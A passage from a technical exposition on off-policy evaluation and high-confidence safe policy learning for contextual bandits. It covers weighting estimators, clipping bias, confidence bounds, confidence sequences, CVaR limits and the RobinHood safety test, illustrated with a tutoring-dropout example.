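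They also estimated the average number of visits to an internet portal from unrepresentative samples of its users. The doubly robust method reduced the typical error by 13.6% on average compared with plain weighting. They expected the method to become common practice.

A recent comparison is less favourable. Zhu (2026), in *From Weighting to Modeling*, went back to the same nine data sets with a logging policy that favoured some actions over others. This time the doubly robust estimate beat plain weighting on only two of the nine. The likeliest reason is the model, since the direct method's bias was larger than in the 2011 experiment on eight of the data sets. A formula from Dudík and colleagues shows why this matters. For a candidate that always picks one action, which the logging policy chose with probability p, each method pays a variance penalty for weighting:

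- inverse propensity weighting: average of [(1 − p)/p] · q²
- doubly robust: average of [(1 − p)/p] · (q̂ − q)²

If the model's errors are larger than the costs it predicts, the correction adds noise. But Zhu's doubly robust figures also show a bias of up to 0.070 with the true propensities, where in theory there should be none, so something else may be affecting them too.

For safety constraints, the choice may matter less than this debate suggests, because serious harms are usually rare. Suppose 2% of students drop out after B, the candidate always chooses B, and the logging policy chose it with probability 0.2. A perfect model would then reduce the variance of plain weighting by less than 2%. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from which few students happened to drop out, and a model that predicts average outcomes can't remove it.

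Zhu also tested inaccurate propensities by multiplying each one by random noise with a standard deviation of 30%. On one data set the typical error of plain weighting rose from 0.070 to 0.319, and on another the error of the doubly robust estimate rose from 0.140 to 0.470. So double robustness gives little protection when the model is poor and the propensities are noisy. Zhu proposes fitting a smooth curve that relates outcomes to propensities instead of dividing by them. With accurate propensities, this method had a smaller error than plain weighting on eight of the nine data sets, and the noise hardly affected it. However, it is not exactly unbiased, which matters if a guarantee has to hold for small logs.

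There is a strong case for keeping the weights when the service has randomised its own decisions and stored the probabilities. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026), an applied study based on a nearly uniform randomised test, uses the doubly robust estimate as its main estimate and also reports self-normalised weighting. It rejects the direct method because the result would again depend on the model, which the randomisation had made unnecessary. Cho and colleagues use plain weighting where their guarantee has to hold for a log of any size, and the doubly robust estimate where the guarantee only has to hold for large logs.

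### Clipping, and which way it errs

An analyst can also limit the influence of single records by capping the weights at some number M:

Ĉ(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ min(M, wᵢ) cᵢ

A smaller cap reduces variance but increases bias. On the ten records, capping the weights at 2 lowers the estimated dropout rate from 0.35 to 0.25. Capping them at 1 lowers it to 0.15, so the candidate passes.

Clipping can only lower the estimated cost, because a cap can only reduce weights and a cost is never negative. With the true dropout rate of 0.24 assumed earlier, a cap of 2 gives an average estimate of 0.18. A larger log would narrow the confidence interval around 0.18 without correcting the error.

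For a reward, the same bias is cautious. A cap of 2 lowers the candidate's weighted pass rate from 0.75 to 0.65, so the service would underrate the new policy and might keep the old one. Much of the work on clipping is about rewards, or about losses rescaled to behave like them, so the view that clipping is cautious does not carry over to a constraint on dropouts. Anyone who reuses the code for a cost column should check the sign first.

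Swaminathan and Joachims identified the problem in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*. With non-negative losses, they point out, the quantity their algorithm minimises is a lower bound on the true loss, when safety requires an upper bound. They shift the losses so that they run from −1 to 0. For a cost between 0 and 1 this means subtracting 1 before weighting and adding it back at the end:

Ĉ(π) = 1 − (1/n) Σᵢ min(M, wᵢ)(1 − cᵢ)

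Now the cap reduces the weighted number of students who stay, so it raises the estimated dropout rate. On the ten records, a cap of 2 raises the estimate from 0.15 to 0.25. Under the assumed true rates, the capped estimate averages 0.30 instead of 0.24, which is an error towards caution.

The shift can greatly increase variance when harm is rare. In the example with a 2% dropout rate, the 98% who stay now contribute the large terms, and the variance before any clipping is about forty times what it was. An analyst must choose between a noisy estimate that errs toward overstating harm and a steadier one that errs toward understating it.

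The direction matters even more when an algorithm searches for the policy with the lowest estimated cost. A policy that would rarely have taken the logged actions has weights near zero, so its estimated cost is also near zero, regardless of how it would affect students. In *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, Swaminathan and Joachims trained policies to assign labels to documents and other items, and shifted the losses to be either positive or negative. On one data set with positive losses, the learned policy did worse than random guessing, and its average weight was 0.000 to three decimal places when it should have been about 1. Policies trained with the self-normalised estimator did about equally well with either sign. The average weight is therefore a quick check to make before trusting any estimate, and in the ten-record log it is 1.2.

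Clipping is one of several ways to shrink weights. Haddouche and Sakhi (2026), in *Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing*, put many of them in a single family, whose members all replace the weighted cost with something closer to zero. One member, logarithmic smoothing, has no sudden cut-off. With costs from −1 to 0, it replaces w·c by

−(π(a|x)/λ) · log(1 − λc/π₀(a|x))

where λ sets the amount of shrinkage. For a beginner who took B and stayed, λ = 0.1 reduces the weight from 3 to about 2.4, while the weight of 0.5 for a beginner who took A and stayed falls only to 0.47. Haddouche and Sakhi define their costs as lying between −1 and 0, so shrinking always errs towards caution. If someone applied the same idea to costs between 0 and 1, it would err the other way.

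Capping the weights can bias a doubly robust estimate up or down, because the model's errors can be positive or negative. In the ten-record log, capping the weights at 1 lowers the estimate from 0.262 to 0.222, but the cap would have raised it if the model had predicted too many dropouts.

Other methods choose the amount of shrinkage automatically. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) describes one that shrinks the weights to minimise a bound on the mean squared error. This is sensible for estimating a reward, but squared error treats an estimate that is 0.05 too low the same as one that is 0.05 too high. When the constraint is a limit on dropouts, only an estimate that is too low can make a harmful policy pass.

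## Theory: turning an estimate into a high-confidence bound

An estimate from a log can be too low by chance, so a service that compares it directly with the limit cannot control how often a harmful policy passes. The safety test instead uses an upper confidence bound U, a number calculated from the log that is at or above the candidate's true dropout rate with probability at least 1 − δ. The candidate passes if U is at most 0.2. A candidate whose true rate is above 0.2 can therefore pass only if U is below its true rate, which happens with probability at most δ.

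*A New Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable* (2019) defines a bound as having guaranteed coverage if it holds with at least the stated probability for every sample size and every distribution of bounded values. Two of the four standard bounds meet this definition. The other two are approximations, and the bounds they give from the same data are usually lower.

### Four standard bounds

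The weighted cost of record i is Xᵢ = wᵢcᵢ, the average over n records is X̄, and the largest value a weighted cost can take is b. If costs are between 0 and 1, b is the largest importance weight.

Hoeffding's inequality gives

U = X̄ + b · √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

The bound assumes that the records are independent and that b is known in advance. In the ten-record log, b is 3, the estimate is 0.35 and δ is 0.05, so the margin is 3 × √(3.00/20) = 1.16 and the bound is 1.51. This is uninformative because a dropout rate cannot exceed 1.

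Hoeffding's margin is the same whether the weighted costs vary a lot or hardly at all. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, proved a bound that uses the sample variance s²:

U = X̄ + √( 2s² ln(2/δ) / n ) + 7b ln(2/δ) / 3(n − 1)

The assumptions are the same, but b is now divided by n − 1 instead of √n, so it affects the bound much less in a large log and more in a small one. For the ten records, the last term alone is 2.87, and the bound is 4.03.

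Student's t bound leaves b out altogether:

U = X̄ + t · s/√n

Here t is the 1 − δ percentile of Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which is 1.83 for ten records. The bound is about 0.90. It assumes that the average X̄ is normally distributed. The central limit theorem makes this nearly true for large logs, but it gives no minimum size.

The bootstrap estimates the distribution of the average from the log. A program draws ten records at random from the log's ten, allowing repeats, and averages their weighted costs. It does this thousands of times and takes the 95th percentile of the averages, which is again 0.90. This assumes that the log resembles the population it came from. A refined version, BCa ("bias-corrected and accelerated"), adjusts the percentile when the data are skewed. For these records it would use roughly the 98th percentile, which is a little above 0.90.

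All four methods can also work from the students who stay. Subtracting a lower bound on the weighted staying rate from 1 gives an upper bound on the dropout rate.

| Method | Guaranteed coverage | Bound from weighted dropouts | Bound from weighted stayers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | yes | 1.51 | 1.31 |
| Empirical Bernstein | yes | 4.03 | 3.75 |
| Student's t | no | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Bootstrap (simple percentile) | no | 0.90 | 0.50 |

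None of these is near the limit of 0.2, so the candidate fails the test whichever method the service uses. The service has to pick the method and the column before it sees the results. If it calculates all eight bounds and keeps the lowest, that bound will be wrong whenever any of the eight is wrong.

### The price of large weights

Suppose a larger log gives an estimate of 0.1. To certify the limit of 0.2, the margin can be at most 0.1, and Hoeffding's inequality then requires

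n ≥ b² ln(1/δ) / (2 × 0.1²)

The requirement grows with the square of the largest weight. The last column of the table shows the result of the same calculation for the empirical Bernstein bound, assuming the largest variance possible when the average is 0.1.

| Largest weight | Records needed, Hoeffding | Records needed, empirical Bernstein (at most) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | about 200 |
| 3 | 1,349 | about 625 |
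| 20 | 59,915 | about 4,200 |

A weight of 20 occurs when the candidate always takes an action that the logging policy took one time in twenty. If the logging policy had taken it one time in three, Hoeffding's inequality would require 1,349 records instead of 59,915. A service that expects to test a new tutorial therefore saves a lot of time by showing the tutorial more often while collecting the log, but more students then take an untested tutorial.

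The problem is far worse when each record is a long episode, because the weight is a product of one ratio per step. Twenty ratios of 3 multiply to about 3.5 billion. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, tested several bounds on 100,000 simulated runs of a standard control task in which a car with a weak engine must get up a hill. The largest possible weighted return was over a billion, but the largest they observed was about 316. The average was 0.191, and the true value had to lie between 0 and 1. They wanted a 95% lower bound because the outcome was a reward. Hoeffding's inequality gave −5,831,000, and the empirical Bernstein bound gave −129,703.

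Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh's own bound gave 0.154. It lowers every weighted return above a threshold c to c, then applies the empirical Bernstein bound to the resulting values, with c in place of b. Lowering these returns cannot raise the average, so a lower bound on the new average is also a lower bound on the original one. A smaller c narrows the gap between the average and its bound but also reduces the average, and the best value here was around 100. The threshold must not depend on the records used to calculate the bound, so they chose it on one-twentieth of the data and calculated the bound on the rest.

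Like any clipping, this errs toward underestimation, which is unsafe for a quantity that must stay low, such as a dropout rate. A service with a dropout limit therefore has to apply the method to the share of students who stay. Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues (2022) call this switch the "mirroring trick" in *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits*.

### How the t bound can approve a harmful policy

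Exact bounds can need so much data that many analysts use approximate ones instead, based on Student's t or the bootstrap. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) cites robotics as a field where data are too scarce for exact bounds. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh call an algorithm "semi-safe" if its guarantee rests on a false but reasonable assumption, such as that the average is normally distributed. They point out that medical researchers commonly rely on the bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) bootstrap.

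They also measured the error rates of 95% lower bounds on data with a long upper tail, like that of weighted rewards. Over 100,000 trials with 20 to 2,000 samples each, the t bound was wrong less than 5% of the time with few samples and approached 5% as the samples grew. BCa stayed close to 5%, and their truncated bound was never wrong. These results are reassuring for a constraint that sets a minimum reward, but a limit on cost needs an upper bound, for which the same long tail causes errors in the other direction.

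Suppose the logging policy gave tutorial B to one student in twenty, whatever the context, and the candidate policy gives it to everyone. One in five students drops out after B. A student who got B and dropped out has a weighted cost of 20, and everyone else has a weighted cost of 0. A weighted cost of 20 has probability 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01, so the true mean is 20 × 0.01 = 0.2. If the service's limit is 0.1, the candidate is unsafe.

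In a log of 100 records, the chance of seeing no such student is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. In those logs the average, the sample variance and the t bound are all 0, so the candidate passes with apparent certainty. The bootstrap also gives 0, because resampling a column of zeros produces only zeros. A "95%" bound is therefore wrong in 37% of logs. With 1,000 records, the t bound is still wrong in 6.6% of logs. From 100 zeros, the empirical Bernstein bound gives 1.74 instead of 0, because it accounts for a possible weighted cost of 20.

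Working from the students who stay puts the long tail on the safe side. In the same example with 100 records, the t bound on the staying rate is wrong in only about 2% of logs. A service that still wants to use the t bound should therefore mirror the cost first, although this gives no guarantee for other distributions.

A bound with guaranteed coverage that is about as tight as Student's t would remove the trade-off between coverage and tightness. *A New Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable* proposes one, but its coverage guarantee was a conjecture when the paper appeared.

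### Constraints made of several averages

A limit on the gap between two groups involves two averages, each with its own uncertainty. The usual approach is to split δ between the two averages, calculate an interval for each, and find the largest gap the intervals allow. If each interval misses its true value with probability at most δ/2, the probability that at least one misses is at most δ. This is called a union bound, and it holds even if the two errors are dependent.

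Suppose a log holds 1,200 beginners with weights up to 3 and 800 advanced students with weights of 1. The estimated dropout rates under the candidate are 0.12 and 0.04, and the gap may be at most 0.15. With δ = 0.05, each group gets 0.025. An interval has two ends that can fail, so each end gets half of that, and ln(1/δ) in Hoeffding's formula becomes ln(2/0.025) = 4.38. The margins are 0.128 for beginners and 0.052 for advanced students. After cutting the intervals off at zero:

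- beginners: 0 to 0.248
- advanced students: 0 to 0.092
- beginners minus advanced: 0 − 0.092 to 0.248 − 0, or −0.092 to 0.248
- absolute gap: 0 to 0.248

The estimated gap is 0.08, but the upper bound on the gap is 0.248, so the candidate fails. With ten times as many students and the same estimates, the intervals shrink to 0.079–0.161 and 0.023–0.057. The upper bound falls to 0.137, so the candidate passes.

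Ratios can be bounded the same way, though not always from above. In the larger log, the beginners' rate is between 1.4 and 6.8 times the advanced students' rate. In the smaller log, the advanced students' rate might be zero, so the ratio has no upper bound.

Interval arithmetic also loses precision when a quantity appears twice in a formula, because it lets each occurrence vary independently. If z lies between 0.1 and 0.3, then z/(z + 0.1) lies between 0.5 and 0.75. Interval arithmetic divides the smallest numerator by the largest denominator, and the largest numerator by the smallest denominator. This gives 0.25 to 1.5, which contains the true range but is wider than necessary. Rewriting the formula as 1/(1 + 0.1/z), where z appears once, recovers the exact range.

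Metevier and colleagues use this arithmetic in RobinHood, their algorithm for fair bandits, but the pseudocode in their appendix has an error. It computes an interval as the estimate plus or minus a margin based on ln(1/δ). Each end can fail with probability δ, so the interval can miss the true value with probability 2δ. Their proof assumes two-sided coverage at level 1 − δ, which requires ln(2/δ). At δ = 0.05, this correction makes Hoeffding's margin about 11% wider. Their t interval has the same error.

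For most constraints the error is harmless. A plain limit on dropout uses only the upper end of one interval. For a gap, if the true dropout rate is higher for beginners than for advanced students, the bound can be too low only if the upper end for beginners is too low or the lower end for advanced students is too high. Only one end of each interval can cause a failure, so the total failure probability stays within δ. The correction does matter when a miss at either end of the same interval could hide a violation, as with a rule that some rate must stay at least 0.1 away from 0.5.

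For a "no loss" constraint, which compares the candidate with a current policy, there is a way to avoid splitting δ. Waudby-Smith and colleagues calculate one number for each record:

θ = w₁r − [1 − w₂(1 − r)]

Here w₁ and w₂ are the record's importance weights under the two policies. The expected value of θ is the difference between the policies' rewards, and θ is never below −1. These two properties are enough for the method to put a lower bound on the difference directly.

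### Looking at the log more than once

All four standard bounds assume that the number of records is fixed in advance. But if a candidate policy narrowly fails, the people running the service will want to wait a month and test it again on the longer log. The final number of records then depends on the earlier results, and the bound's guarantee no longer holds. With δ = 0.05 and two tests, the chance of approving a given unsafe policy can be close to 10%, and it rises with every further test.

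A service that plans ten tests can use δ/10 for each, which makes Hoeffding's margin about a third wider. If it doesn't fix the number of tests in advance, it needs a confidence sequence, which is a series of bounds, one for each sample size, that are all correct simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ. The service can then test after every record and stop at any time.

*Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (2021) builds such sequences from an imaginary bet. Let Yᵢ = wᵢ(1 − cᵢ) be the weighted outcome for a student who stays, and suppose somebody claims that the candidate's true staying rate is m. A gambler starts with 1 and stakes half of his money on each record. The half he stakes gets multiplied by Yᵢ/m, so his total gets multiplied by

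1/2 + Yᵢ/(2m)

If the claim is true, Yᵢ/m averages 1 and the game is fair. Ville's inequality states that in a fair game the chance of ever reaching 20 times the starting money is at most 1 in 20. So if the gambler reaches that multiple, the service can reject m at δ = 0.05. The lower bound on the staying rate is the smallest m it can't reject.

On the ten-record log, the gambler would end with about 72 if the claimed staying rate were 0.3 and about 14 if it were 0.4. The amount is 20 at a claim of about 0.376. The lower bound on the staying rate is therefore about 0.376, and the upper bound on the dropout rate is about 0.62. This dropout bound is far tighter than Hoeffding's 1.31 from the same column and slightly tighter than the t bound. Its coverage is guaranteed at every sample size, but it is still three times the limit.

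The method needs only that Yᵢ is never negative, so it also works when the largest weight is unknown. Waudby-Smith and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a trial that gives a new treatment to one patient in five, but to only one in a thousand in a small high-risk group. Most weights are then at most 5, but a bound that depends on the largest possible weight has to use 1,000.

They extend the method to logging policies that change in response to earlier records, as long as those policies give some probability to every action the candidate might take. They also add a model's predictions, as in the doubly robust estimate. This narrows the bounds in large logs when the model is good but widens them in small logs. In one of their simulations with a fixed sample size, the betting bound was tighter than the truncated bound of Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, though they call the comparison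 "by no means comprehensive".

The betting bound assumes that the candidate's true rate stays the same over time. In another simulation, the rate changed abruptly after 1,000 records and the bound missed it. Waudby-Smith and colleagues give a separate bound for the average rate so far, which remains valid when the rate drifts. This is the right bound for a service whose students change from term to term, but an average over past terms may not describe the next one.

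### Limits on something other than an average

The average cost can be low even when a few students fare very badly. Suppose the cost is now the share of a term's work that a student loses, from 0 to 1. A service might want to limit the average cost among the worst-off 10% of students, a measure known as conditional value-at-risk (CVaR).

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits*, estimate the whole distribution of outcomes and calculate such measures from it. For any level t, the estimated share of students with a cost of at most t is the weighted share in the log, capped at 1:

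F̂(t) = min( 1, (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ · 1[cᵢ ≤ t] )

Here 1[cᵢ ≤ t] is 1 if the student's cost is at most t and 0 otherwise. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most

ε = w_max · √( 8 ln(4/δ) / n )

at every t simultaneously, where w_max is the largest weight. For costs between 0 and 1, the error in the average is then at most ε, and the error in the CVaR of the worst-off share α is at most ε/α. Because all of these follow from one estimate of the distribution, a service can limit the average, the variance and the CVaR together without splitting δ.

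Dividing by α greatly increases the number of records needed. With weights up to 3 and δ = 0.05, keeping the error in the average below 0.1 takes about 32,000 records by this method. Doing the same for the worst-off 10% takes about 3.2 million. Huang and colleagues also give a version that depends mainly on the average squared weight. For the tutoring candidate, the average squared weight is 1.6 when 60% of students are beginners, which lowers the requirement to about 570,000 records. Better methods might reduce these numbers, but *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes* (2022) shows that no method can make the error shrink at a faster rate than 1/√n, for either the average or CVaR.

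The theorem of Huang and colleagues does not cover value-at-risk, the loss that only the worst-off 10% exceed, because a tiny change in the distribution can change it a lot. A limit on value-at-risk is still easy to test, because "the value-at-risk is at most half a term" means the same as "at most 10% of students lose more than half a term". That is a limit on the average of a yes-or-no outcome, so any of the ordinary bounds works, and the test needs far fewer records than one for CVaR. But value-at-risk does not measure how much the worst-off 10% lose.

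A student choosing a course may care more about his own outcome than about the average. Wan, Li and Wu (2025), in *PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits*, construct an interval for a single new case under a policy that nobody has run. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", which here means that, with probability at least 1 − δ over logs, the interval contains the outcomes of at least a share 1 − ε of future cases (this ε is the tolerated share of misses, not the error above). Earlier methods guaranteed only that the interval would be right with probability 1 − ε averaged over logs and cases together, so an unlucky log could produce intervals that were wrong much more often.

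Their algorithm first makes the log look as if the candidate had produced it. It keeps each record with probability w/B, where B is the largest weight, and throws the rest away. With the tutoring policies, it keeps every beginner who took B, one in six of the beginners who took A, and a third of the advanced students. On average a share 1/B of the log survives. The algorithm fits a model to some of the surviving records to predict a range of outcomes for each context, and then uses the other M records to calibrate the range. It widens the range until at most k of the M outcomes fall outside, where k is the largest number for which

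Pr( Binomial(M, ε) ≤ k ) ≤ δ

With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and M = 100, k is 4. The interval may miss only 4 of the 100 calibration outcomes, even though the target miss rate is one in ten. This stricter limit protects against a calibration set that makes the interval look more reliable than it is by chance. With fewer than 29 calibration records, no k works and the interval is infinitely wide. If half of the surviving records go to calibration, getting 29 calibration records takes about 174 logged records when B is 3 and about 1,160 when B is 20.

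More data will not shrink such an interval to a point, because students with the same context still have different outcomes. Wan and colleagues also note that, without further assumptions, no useful interval can guarantee the same coverage in every context. An interval that is right for 90% of all students may be right for a much smaller share of beginners. To protect beginners, a service has to calibrate on beginners alone, which requires at least 29 of their records.

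## Theory: learning a policy that must pass a safety test

The bounds in the previous section apply to a policy someone picked before looking at the log. A learning algorithm compares many policies on the log and keeps the one that does best, which may have done well only by luck.

Suppose the tutoring service has twenty new tutorials and gives each to a different group of 200 students. The true dropout rate is just above the limit of 0.2 for all twenty, so none is safe. The service tests each tutorial on its group's data with a 95% bound, so each has a 5% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The lowest of the twenty observed dropout rates averages about 0.15, so the tutorial with the best result also looks much better than it is.

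This is the multiple-comparisons problem, which Cho, Pop and colleagues (2024) call "hypothesis fishing" in *CSPI-MT*. Dividing δ by the number of policies is impossible for most learning algorithms, because they adjust continuous parameters and so choose among infinitely many policies.

The simplest remedy is to choose a policy on one part of the log and test only that policy on the other part.

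### RobinHood step by step

The user of RobinHood, an algorithm by Metevier and colleagues, supplies the log, one or more constraints g, and a failure probability δ for each constraint. Each g is a formula built from quantities that the algorithm can estimate from the log, such as the dropout rate among beginners.

1. RobinHood splits the log into a candidate part and a test part. In all of the published experiments, 40% of the records that RobinHood received went to the candidate part.
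2. It searches for the policy with the highest score, using only the candidate part. If a policy's predicted upper bound on every g is zero or less, its score is its estimated reward. Otherwise its score is r_min minus the sum of the positive predicted bounds, where r_min is the lowest estimated reward of any policy.
3. It calculates the upper confidence bound on every g for the winning policy, using only the test part.
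4. If all of these bounds are zero or less, it returns the policy. Otherwise it returns No Solution Found.

The scoring rule ranks every policy expected to fail the safety test below every policy expected to pass. Among those expected to fail, policies with smaller violations score higher, so the search can move towards safety even when it starts from unsafe policies.

The predicted bound in step 2 forecasts the result of step 3. RobinHood takes the estimate from the candidate part, calculates the margin for a sample as large as the test part, and doubles that margin. Suppose the service has 10,000 records, with 6,000 in the test part, and weights of at most 3. At δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's margin is 0.047, and the doubled margin is 0.095. If r_min is 0.40, three policies might score as follows.

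| Policy | Estimated reward | Estimated dropout rate | Predicted bound on dropout | Predicted bound on g | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.185 | −0.015 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.225 | +0.025 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.275 | +0.075 | 0.325 |

Policy 1 is selected for the safety test, which uses the ordinary margin. The policy passes if its estimated dropout rate on the test part of the data is at most 0.153.

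Without the doubling, the search would have chosen policy 2, with a predicted bound of 0.177. But its estimate of 0.13 is probably too low, because the search favours policies whose harm happens to be underestimated on the candidate part. If the estimate were modestly higher on the test part, the policy would fail. RobinHood widens the intervals only in the search. The search doesn't use the test part, so the estimates there don't have this bias, and wider intervals would only produce more refusals. The factor of two is a rule of thumb, and the safety guarantee does not depend on it.

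Metevier and colleagues search with CMA-ES, which draws a batch of parameter settings, scores them, and draws the next batch closer to the best ones. It needs only the scores, so it works with any g. *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* argues that this kind of black-box search is hard to apply to large, high-dimensional data. This is a serious problem for a recommender system with millions of parameters, but much less so for a loan policy with twenty inputs. The same NeurIPS reviewer suggested a fix, gradient descent with a penalty for violating the constraint, which a service could use in step 2 without losing the guarantee.

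### Proof of the safety guarantee

Let θ be the policy that the search selects, and let U(θ) be the upper bound on g(θ) computed from the test part of the data. With one constraint, the proof has four steps.

1. If RobinHood returns an unsafe policy, then g(θ) > 0 and U(θ) ≤ 0.
2. Therefore g(θ) > U(θ), which means that the confidence bound has failed for θ.
3. Once the candidate part is given, θ is a fixed policy. The test part is independent of the candidate part, so it is still a fresh sample, and the bound fails with probability at most δ.
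4. This is true for every possible candidate part, so the overall probability of returning an unsafe policy is also at most δ.

Only step 3 uses independence. Metevier and colleagues cover it in one line, substituting the selected policy into a bound for fixed policies. This substitution would be invalid if the test records had influenced the search, because the search would then favour policies whose harm is underestimated on those records.

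The proof holds for any search method. A poor method leads to poor policies or frequent refusals, but not to more unsafe policies. In practice, though, the independence is easy to lose. The same student may have records in both parts, or an analyst may look at the test part before choosing the policy's inputs. The most tempting mistake is to change the settings after No Solution Found and rerun the algorithm on the same test part.

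Thomas and colleagues stated in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* that the chance of accepting at least one bad policy in k runs is at most 2δ. Thomas (2017) corrects this limit to kδ in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*. With δ = 0.05, the limit for five runs is 25%, not 10%.

The version that Thomas and colleagues recommend for practical use does not meet even that guarantee exactly. It keeps old test records after the policy changes, so the test set grows. The result of an early test determines which policy collects the next records, those records influence the next candidate, and the algorithm then tests that candidate partly on the old test records. They expected the resulting bias to be small. In their three case studies, the algorithm wrongly accepted a policy less than 0.6% of the time, when 5% was allowed. These results are encouraging, but they don't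 prove that the error rate will stay within the limit on other problems.

The guarantee also covers only g. The NeurIPS reviewer who thought the paper emphasised fairness too much added that fairness also depends on how people build a model and where they use it, and the proof supports this objection. If a lender defines g as the difference in approval rates between men and women, the guarantee still holds when the approved women get worse terms.

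### When the algorithm returns a policy

An algorithm that always answered No Solution Found would meet the safety guarantee. Metevier and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, called consistency. As the log grows, the probability that RobinHood returns a policy approaches 1, provided that:

- at least one policy has g below zero by more than a small fixed margin;
- g changes continuously with the quantities in its formula;
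- small changes in a policy's parameters cause only small changes in its score, except at the boundaries between countably many regions;
- the estimated reward of every policy converges to its true reward;
- the confidence intervals shrink to the true values.

With a large enough log, the predicted bounds are close to the true values of g. Unsafe or barely safe policies then score below r_min, while a clearly safe policy scores its estimated reward. The highest-scoring policy therefore has g clearly below zero. The bound from the test part is also close to the true g, so this policy passes the safety test. The third condition ensures that the estimates converge for all policies together, which is necessary because the search chooses among infinitely many. The argument also assumes that the search finds the highest-scoring policy, which CMA-ES does not guarantee.

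The theorem gives no sample size, as a NeurIPS reviewer noted. For the dropout limit of 0.2, we can make a rough estimate using Hoeffding's margin with weights up to 3 and a 40/60 split. If the safest useful policy has a true dropout rate of 0.15, about 36,000 records are needed for that rate plus the doubled margin to fit under the limit. If its true rate is 0.19, about 900,000 are needed.

The same reviewer called the first condition very strong, and it can fail in ordinary cases. In the first tutoring example, with text and video tutorials, suppose the service wants a dropout rate of at most 5% and a score gap between beginners and others of at most 0.15. Giving every beginner the video helps with both. But the gap falls to 0.15 only if at least half of the other students also get the video, and the dropout rate is then 5.4%. No policy meets both limits, so more records won't help.

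The service can't tell from the answer No Solution Found alone whether its log is too small, its constraints conflict, or the search missed a good policy. One reviewer suggested returning a uniformly random policy instead, arguing that it would be fair. Such a policy does satisfy a limit on differences in approval rates, since a lender who flips a coin for every applicant approves both groups equally often. In the tutoring example, however, the coin flip leads to a dropout rate of 7.2% and a score gap of 0.20, so it breaks both limits.

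### Fewer refusals from a split log

Splitting the data also leaves fewer records for the policy search and fewer for proving safety in the test. Cho and colleagues argue in *CSPI-MT* that existing methods have to return to the current policy too often.

One cause is overfitting. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* uses only a fifth of the log for the search. When that part is small, the search tends to find a policy that should do exceptionally well and pass easily, but then fails. Thomas and colleagues reduce this problem by searching only among mixtures of a new policy π and the initial policy π₀:

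μ(a|x) = α π(a|x) + (1 − α) π₀(a|x)

Suppose the initial policy is the logging policy from the ten-record log, which gives beginners tutorial B with probability 0.2. With α = 0.5, a mixture of this policy and any policy π gives them B with probability between 0.1 and 0.6. The largest possible weight on a beginner who took B falls from 5 to 3.

A small α reduces overfitting but limits how good the policy can be. The algorithm chooses α by cross-validation. It divides the search records into up to 20 groups, learns on all but one, and checks the result on the remaining group. In the simulated task with the underpowered car, cross-validation lowered the number of runs needed for a guaranteed improvement from 900 to 400. It also takes a lot of computing time, which Thomas and colleagues list as a main drawback of their algorithms.

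Another cause is that only one candidate is tested. Cho and colleagues choose several candidates on the smaller part of the data and test them all on the larger part. Their policies treat everyone whose score is at or above a cutoff. Two policies differ only for people with scores between their cutoffs, so the method estimates the difference from those people alone.

Testing five candidates with a union bound would require a margin of 2.33 standard errors instead of 1.64. But policies with similar cutoffs have strongly correlated estimates, and the method uses these correlations to find a smaller multiplier that still covers all five. The guarantee is only approximate in small logs because the method assumes the estimates are normally distributed.

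### Improvement over the current policy

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* deals with one kind of constraint, a minimum reward that the user sets. The algorithm returns a policy only if a lower confidence bound on the policy's reward is at least that minimum. Thomas and colleagues set the minimum in their experiments to an estimate of the initial policy's reward.

Cho and colleagues object that this treats the estimate as exact. Suppose the service estimates its current pass rate at 0.63 from 1,000 students, while the true rate is 0.65. The standard error is about 0.015, so an error of this size is not unusual. A new policy with a true pass rate of 0.64 then meets the requirement, although it is worse than the current one. *CSPI-MT* avoids this by testing the difference between the two policies directly.

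### Bounds that hold for every policy

A service can avoid splitting the log if its bounds hold for all policies simultaneously, because the bound for the chosen policy is then valid even if the search used every record.

For a finite list of policies, a union bound is enough. With 1,000 policies, ln(1/δ) in Hoeffding's formula becomes ln(1,000/δ), which makes the margin 1.82 times as wide at δ = 0.05. With a million policies, it is 2.37 times as wide. This method fails for an infinite class, where PAC-Bayes bounds usually replace it. Sakhi, Alquier and Chopin (2023) developed these bounds for this problem in *PAC-Bayesian Offline Contextual Bandits With Guarantees*.

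They treat a policy as a random choice among fixed rules, each of which assigns one action to every context. In the ten-record example there are four rules, because there are two kinds of student and two tutorials. A policy corresponds to a distribution Q over the rules. The analyst also fixes a reference distribution P before seeing the data, usually one that represents the logging policy. The distance between them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

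KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(d) ln( Q(d)/P(d) ), summed over the rules d

If the draws for beginners and advanced students are independent, the candidate from the ten-record example has a KL of 0.4 ln(0.5) + 0.6 ln(3), or 0.38. A policy that always gives beginners B has a KL of ln(5), or 1.61.

Haddouche and Sakhi restate a particularly simple bound, based on the logarithmically smoothed estimate. Costs run from −1 to 0, so a student who stays counts as −1 and a dropout as 0. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every Q:

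C(π_Q) ≤ Ĉ(π_Q) + ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) ) / (λn)

Here λ is the amount of smoothing, fixed in advance. The proof is short.

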